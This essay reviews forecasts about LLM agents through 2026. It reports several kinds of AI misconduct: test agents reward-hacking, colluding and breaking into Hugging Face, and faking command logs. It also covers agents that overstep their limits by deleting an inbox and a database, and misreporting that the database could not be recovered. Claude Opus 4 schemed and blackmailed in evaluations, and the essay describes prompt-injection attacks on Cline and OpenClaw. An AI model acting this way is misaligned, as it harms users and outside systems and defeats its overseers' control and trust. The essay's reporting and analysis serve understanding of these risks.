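His simpler proposal came from Amjad Masad, the head of the coding company Replit, who called making money the ultimate test of an LLM agent. Mowshowitz wanted to know how much direction the agent needed, whether it still made a profit after costs, and whether it could keep growing. He asked people to commit in advance to a result that would worry them, so that they couldn't explain it away.

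The company Andon Labs later built a simulated version called Vending-Bench. An agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2 for its vending machine. In the first results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, against about $840 for the one person who tried it. But in its worst run, the model finished with less than the initial $500.

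In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, a small self-service store in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month in 2025. Claude could look for suppliers, change prices and message customers, while people restocked the shelves. The store lost money. Employees talked Claude into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

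Andon Labs has since opened an AI-run shop in San Francisco and an AI-run café in Stockholm. Willison reports that the café's AI manager ordered 120 eggs in the first week of inventory. In a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin (2026) described AI managers at the two businesses dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. He still counted complex real-world tasks among the main things models struggle with.

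The money test would probably have been too late as a warning. Within weeks of Wiblin's recording, agents had done serious damage without running a business.

### Whether weak agents teach anything about strong ones

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (December 2023) disputes the idea that people can learn from weak agents. Pessimists worry about a system that can plan and deceive as humans do, only better. The post argues that language models aren't that kind of system, so their good behaviour is no evidence about it, just as studying gorilla brains won't help anyone win a debate on moral philosophy. It also warns against taking comfort in AutoGPT. If models are safe because they lack some ability, adding that ability also removes the safety, and developers may not notice when that happens.

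A commenter said that "nearly no data" was an overstatement. The commenter argued that future agents might do their dangerous planning in written language, as current ones do, and that researchers could set up careful experiments that make today's models misbehave. The post's author conceded that the title might have been clickbait but mostly stood by it.

The post's boldest prediction, that language models trained in the same way would remain safe and without agency even at 1,000 times the size, has held up badly. A defender could reasonably reply that reinforcement learning on long tasks was the very change the post warned about. But that reply means accepting that language models can become dangerous agents through more training, without a wholly new kind of system.

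### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Greenblatt and two METR researchers found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. The agents had a narrow goal inside a test and pursued it outside, which is close to the danger Mowshowitz saw in his game.

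In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The harm was limited but not trivial. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's research systems, but OpenAI reported no effect on customer data.

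People noticed the trouble well before the attack. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and found agents on the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team rebuilt it, unintentionally wiping the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed. Agents had a new board by July 8. OpenAI said the people handling the July response didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Mowshowitz's third step therefore happened, but his fourth did not, since the people who first noticed the problem didn't get it corrected.

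Reward hacking was already familiar from very weak systems, but this even older warning did not prevent it from recurring. OpenAI's account of the incident describes a boat-racing game from about a decade earlier, in which an agent kept collecting the same targets for points and never finished the race. During one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents still increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it.

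Herd was right that plain-English reasoning would help, since investigators of the incident could work out the agents' motives from it. But understanding didn't stop the agents. One wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Some dropped their own tasks and worked for what they called the swarm, a version of the drift Herd had warned about. Readable logs also weren't always accurate, since more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands.

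OpenAI made corrections afterwards by locking away the main model's weights, delaying its leading reinforcement learning runs, tightening the isolation of its tests and putting more computing power into monitoring what models write as they reason. It is harder to tell from outside whether these corrections are enough. Greenblatt notes that his team's agreement with OpenAI excluded the safeguards and the planned fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations that would cover such fixes.

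States also put pressure on OpenAI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and California sued it in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. If the suit succeeds, ignoring an early warning will become more expensive, which would make Mowshowitz's fourth step more plausible.

On November 30, by contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, Anthropic took this precaution without needing a fire alarm. But Axios had reported in August that Anthropic's models had also hacked real systems during tests, so the company had its own warnings to consider.

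AutoGPT seems to have contributed little to this record. Its users learned that agents get stuck in loops, forget things and invent facts, none of which resembles hundreds of agents pooling their work. The warning that mattered came from a model OpenAI had trained for internal use. Outsiders heard about that model only after the damage, so public tinkering with weak agents couldn't gradually expose them to it.

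Gradual progress did help in one respect. These agents put much more effort into fooling the scoring program than into fooling people, so investigators could reconstruct a good deal of what happened. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, doubts that the next group will be as easy to catch. She points out that six months earlier, the typical publicly known reward hack was a single agent editing its own tests. She thinks this may be the last warning shot this clear. Mowshowitz wrote that the attack moved too fast for people to respond, and that Hugging Face could hope to keep up only by using AI of its own.

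## What became of the 24 predictions

Mowshowitz put no probabilities on his predictions and dated only three of them (nos. 20, 21 and 24). He apologised for this in the post, saying he couldn't tell whether to think in weeks, months or years. The only workable test for the other 21 is whether they had come true by December 2026, which is generous because it gives them more than three and a half years.

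In the table, "right" means the main claim came true, by the deadline if he gave one. "Partly" means an important part failed or remains unproven. Three predictions are too vague to score, because it is hard to describe a plausible 2026 in which they would be false.

| No. | Prediction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For now, agents stay limited and overhyped, with no run of major feats or incidents | Right | Early agents got stuck on simple errands |
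| 2 | They become useful for bounded tasks made of familiar steps | Right | Early users reported research and sales prospecting |
| 3 | The best ones are narrower, less automatic and closely checked for a while | Right | AutoGPT itself became a tool for building fixed workflows |
| 4 | Microsoft's and Google's office assistants overshadow agents for a time | Partly | They reached offices first, but ChatGPT drew far more users |
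| 5 | Mainstream products use agents behind the scenes, with human approval | Right | Operator asked before it ordered goods or sent email |
| 6 | Agents become the right tool for multi-step tasks and customer service | Right | Coding is the clearest case |
| 7 | Services help people build agents, mostly by talking to one | Right | OpenAI released a conversational builder in November 2023 |
| 8 | People ask a chatbot for something and it starts an agent | Right | ChatGPT did this from July 2025 |
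| 9 | People treat more and more whole tasks as single requests | Too vague | Almost any progress would confirm it |
| 10 | A gap widens between fields that allow agents and fields that don't | Too vague | Rules and risks always differ between fields |
| 11 | Economic pressure gives more agents more authority | Right | Companies adopted OpenClaw despite its security problems |
| 12 | Pressure grows to let agents off the leash and have them care less about harm | Partly | Users skip approvals, but demand for amoral agents is less clear |
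| 13 | Popular agents assign tasks to their users and plan their days | Too vague | "Popular" and "many people" set no threshold |
| 14 | Prompt injection is a major problem | Right | Attackers used it against real products |
| 15 | Foolish users burn ever larger sums, some of it in crypto | Partly | Losses happened, but a steady climb is unproven |
| 16 | At least one system spreads widely when it really shouldn't | Right | OpenClaw fits, though its creator disagrees |
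| 17 | GPT-5 versions are much more robust and a lot scarier | Right | They could complete far longer tasks |
| 18 | Testing GPT-5-level models for danger is not a trivial job | Right | METR ran short of sufficiently long tasks |
| 19 | Evaluators find alarming things and companies release anyway | Partly | Claude Opus 4 fits, GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't |
| 20 | Agents that nobody can shut down are loose by the end of 2023 | Wrong | The agents of 2023 were too weak |
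| 21 | A popular world of LLM characters appears within a year, and lots more in 2024 | Wrong | Small experiments appeared, but no hit game |
| 22 | An LLM agent shows that it can take over a virtual world | Partly | One won a game that was about conquest |
| 23 | Such worlds make virtual reality boom | Wrong | Headset sales fell |
| 24 | All of this looks silly and wrong, probably by the end of May | Wrong | Most of it held up |

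Of the 21 predictions that could have failed, 12 were right, 5 were partly right and 4 were wrong. A few were unlikely to fail. For example, hardly anyone in 2023 expected GPT-5 to be easy to test.

### From AutoGPT to OpenClaw

The first reported uses were modest. Fortune (2023) described people using BabyAGI for sales prospecting and AutoGPT to research products or prepare for podcasts. Some people also used such programs to write and debug software. These tasks mostly consist of familiar steps, as Mowshowitz expected (no. 2).

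AutoGPT's history is the best evidence for prediction 3, that useful agents would at first be less automatic. A company formed around the project, hired most of its maintainers and raised a reported $12 million in 2023, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. But the company did not turn the original loop into its main product. *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform* (Richards, 2024) announced a system in which the user builds an agent out of blocks. A block might fetch an email, call an LLM or choose between two branches. Richards promised "specific constraints" that would make the results predictable, and defined an agent as "essentially an automated workflow", which need not contain any AI.

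For the invented report on bicycle lights, a user of the new platform could connect a search block to an LLM block that extracts prices, and connect that to a block that saves a file. The model no longer chooses the next step, so it can't pick "do_nothing" or download the same article repeatedly. It also can't look for a second source unless the user planned for that. Many of these workflows aren't agents by Willison's definition, which requires the model to call tools in a loop.

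The company stayed small, with eight full-time employees and seven part-time contractors, according to OpenUK's *Case study* (2024). AutoGPT's documentation still describes a workflow platform, and the original program survives as AutoGPT Classic. The project's code page had about 186,900 stars by August 2026, more than half of them from its first few weeks.

The large companies moved slowly too. Microsoft began selling its Copilot for Office to businesses in November 2023, when general-purpose agents still worked poorly. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used screenshots to operate a web browser, on January 23, 2025. It asked the user to confirm before it submitted an order or sent an email, the kind of human approval Mowshowitz had in mind (no. 5). On OSWorld, a test of general computer use, it completed 38.1% of tasks, compared with 72.4% for people.

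In July 2025 OpenAI built Operator's browser control into ChatGPT, so users could ask the chatbot for something and have it start an agent (no. 8). OpenAI removed that version in August 2026 and directed its users to newer products.

Coding agents caught on faster. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI followed with Codex in April. By March 2026, Codex had more than two million weekly users. Programmers could give these tools a limited task and run tests on the result, so an error did less harm than it would in an email to a customer.

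OpenClaw was closer to what AutoGPT had tried to be. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025, under another name. It is free, runs on the user's computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as Signal or Telegram. It sends its prompts to an outside model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's, and can then read email, manage a calendar or run programs. By March 2026 it had 247,000 stars, more than AutoGPT had ever collected, ending a period of a little under three years in which the most popular agents had to be narrow.

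Outside the list, Mowshowitz guessed that important economic effects would start when agents had something like GPT-4.5 "with good bandwidth", or in about a year if such a model took a long time to arrive. A year was too short, since agents were still mostly demonstrations in April 2024.

Mowshowitz's guess about model quality got the level of ability roughly right, though he probably had some luck with the name GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the same week that Anthropic released Claude Code, which Anthropic later said had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue by November. But GPT-4.5 had little to do with Claude Code's success. It was a larger chat model, while the coding agents relied on models trained with reinforcement learning.

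### Prompt injection and OpenClaw

Prompt injection is text placed in a web page, email or file that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. It works because a scaffold puts the user's request and the text of a web page into the same prompt. The model can tell them apart only by their wording, and it sometimes follows the wrong one.

Krebs on Security (2026), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, describes an attack on Cline, a coding assistant. Cline's developers had set up Claude to sort incoming problem reports, and anyone could start a Claude session by filing one. On January 28, 2026, an attacker filed a report whose title looked like a note about performance but contained an instruction to install a package from a particular address. The system did not check the title for hostile text. The attacker then used several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official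 Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers whose owners had not asked for it.

The injection was only the first step in that chain, but it gave a stranger a way in through a public form. Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. An agent that reads its owner's email has the first two, and if it can also reply, it has the third. Mowshowitz had named email and free internet access as the things people would regret giving an agent (no. 14).

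Attackers have continued to target AI systems. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. It is harder to tell whether careless users had a "high probability" of regret, as Mowshowitz wrote, because users who took the same risk as the victims but came to no harm don't make the news.

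OpenClaw is the strongest candidate for a system that spread when it shouldn't have (no. 16). In January 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of its control interfaces open to the public internet. Anyone who reached a badly configured one could read the owner's passwords and months of private messages. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, investigated this and other OpenClaw incidents and listed prompt injection among the common techniques. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that between January 27 and February 1, researchers found more than 230 harmful add-ons that posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trading programs. One of OpenClaw's own maintainers warned that the project was far too dangerous for people who couldn't use a command line.

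Steinberger thinks critics exaggerate OpenClaw's security risks. In a post on the project's website, he counts 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30, 2026, of which the project closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports marked critical. He also objects to a study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, because the researchers had switched off the guardrails. He writes that OpenClaw is built for one trusted person per agent, and that anyone who shares an agent also shares its access.

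This fairly answers some of the headlines, but it leaves 535 published reports, or almost five a day. "One trusted person" also doesn't deal with prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't need to be a user and can succeed if a trusted owner lets the agent open a malicious email. *The Register* found that OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, still did not automatically turn on its sandbox for untrusted code.

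None of this slowed adoption much. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February. That month Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus, but by May his company was testing a product based on it. China restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies and banks, while several Chinese local governments tried to build an industry around it. Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found the exposed interfaces, wrote that the economics made widespread adoption "inevitable regardless of the security tradeoffs involved". That is close to Mowshowitz's prediction about economic pressure (no. 11).

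Many users also let their agents act without asking for approval at each step, though they seem to do this more for convenience than because they want an agent that cares less about harm (no. 12). Requiring approval doesn't always help. Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting, and it began deleting her inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

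Yue lost emails rather than money. Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies, had a more serious scare with Replit's coding agent in July 2025. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission. By his account, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then told him wrongly that he couldn't restore it. Amjad Masad, who runs Replit, apologised publicly.

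An agent also lost cryptocurrency, as Mowshowitz had gleefully expected (no. 15). In March 2025, an attacker got into the control panel of an agent called aixbt and had it send 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. Mowshowitz predicted that losses would grow by orders of magnitude, which a few cases can't establish. Companies also have good reasons to keep such errors quiet.

### Alarming tests and what companies did next

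Mowshowitz thought evaluators of a GPT-5-level model would most likely find things that everyone would once have called disqualifying. He expected the company to then announce safeguards, loosen its standards and release the model anyway (no. 19).

For GPT-5 itself, this mostly didn't happen. METR tested it in 2025 and judged it unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released a few months earlier, in May 2025, fits the prediction much better. According to Anthropic's report on the model, the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. In another test, Anthropic let the model discover that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and the model usually tried to blackmail him. Anthropic trained the model further and added safeguards before releasing it.

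Events followed the sequence Mowshowitz described. In 2023, many people would have said that a model which blackmails its developers should not be released. In Anthropic's defence, the engineer it blackmailed was fictional, the scenario left the model few other options, and Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo rejected. Anthropic may also have been sincere about its safeguards.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, counts against Mowshowitz's prediction that a company that found something alarming in a model would most likely release it anyway. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra,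 in November, so the decision set it back only weeks, and the break-in at Hugging Face had already made such problems much harder to dismiss. Since Mowshowitz only called release the most likely outcome, one case like this weakens his prediction without refuting it.

He was much further off in predicting that, by the end of 2023, someone would have set an agent loose on the internet that nobody could control or shut down (no. 20). No known case from that year comes close. An agent built on GPT-4 needed OpenAI to answer every prompt, so OpenAI could stop it by cancelling one account. An agent built on an open model couldn't have been stopped that way, but open models such as Vicuna were still far too weak. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on a model that OpenAI controlled.

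### Virtual worlds

After reading about Smallville, Mowshowitz expected early game worlds full of LLM characters within months, a popular and fun one within a year, and many in 2024 (no. 21). The early systems did arrive. In August 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz released AI Town, a free kit for building worlds like Smallville. But no such world became a popular game in 2024.

The closest match was inZOI, a life simulation similar to *The Sims* that the South Korean publisher Krafton released in March 2025. It sold a million copies in its first week. A small language model could direct some of the characters, but only as an experimental option, so most buyers probably wanted the game for other features, such as designing houses and characters' looks. Cost may explain part of the delay. Smallville was expensive to run, while a character that runs on ordinary code costs almost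 nothing once the player has bought the game.

A more famous gathering of LLM characters was Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Krebs on Security reports that it had more than 1.5 million registered agents in less than a week, and that they founded a religion around a giant lobster. But the agents had posted only a little over 100,000 messages, so most had presumably never written anything. The site also had no way at first to check that a poster was an AI. Moltbook was a text forum, and it opened two years after the prediction's deadline.

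LLM agents showed some ability to take over (no. 22). In 2025, the media company Every had several models play *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate in private while they fight for control of Europe. OpenAI's o3 won most often, largely by deceiving its allies. But the goal of *Diplomacy* is conquest, so these wins are weak evidence of how agents would behave in other worlds. In 2024, the company Altera put up to 1,000 agents into *Minecraft* for Project Sid, which was more open-ended. The agents took up different jobs, voted on taxes and spread a joke religion, but none seized control.

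Prediction 23 was that virtual reality would grow greatly because people would want to visit these worlds. The market research firm Counterpoint estimated that headset shipments fell 12% in 2024, the third straight annual fall.

### Which kinds of prediction held up

Mowshowitz predicted the direction of change much better than its timing. All three dated predictions failed, and his guess of a year for economic effects was also too short. The last prediction, that the whole list would soon look silly, failed because so many of the others came true.

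The 12 successes are also less impressive than 12 separate insights would be, because several follow from one belief, that agents would improve and people would trust them with more. Anyone who held that belief in April 2023 could have predicted chatbots that start agents, better results with GPT-5 and growing pressure to deploy. That belief still had some value, since Constantin, who knew the subject well, expected the opposite.

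Mowshowitz did best on security and on how people would use agents at work. Those predictions only required people to behave in familiar ways, since attackers will try any input they can reach and users will grant whatever permissions make a tool convenient. The entertainment predictions depended on one another. Someone had to make an LLM world cheap enough to run and fun enough to play, and players had to like it enough to buy headsets. The first step failed, so the boom in virtual reality didn't happen.
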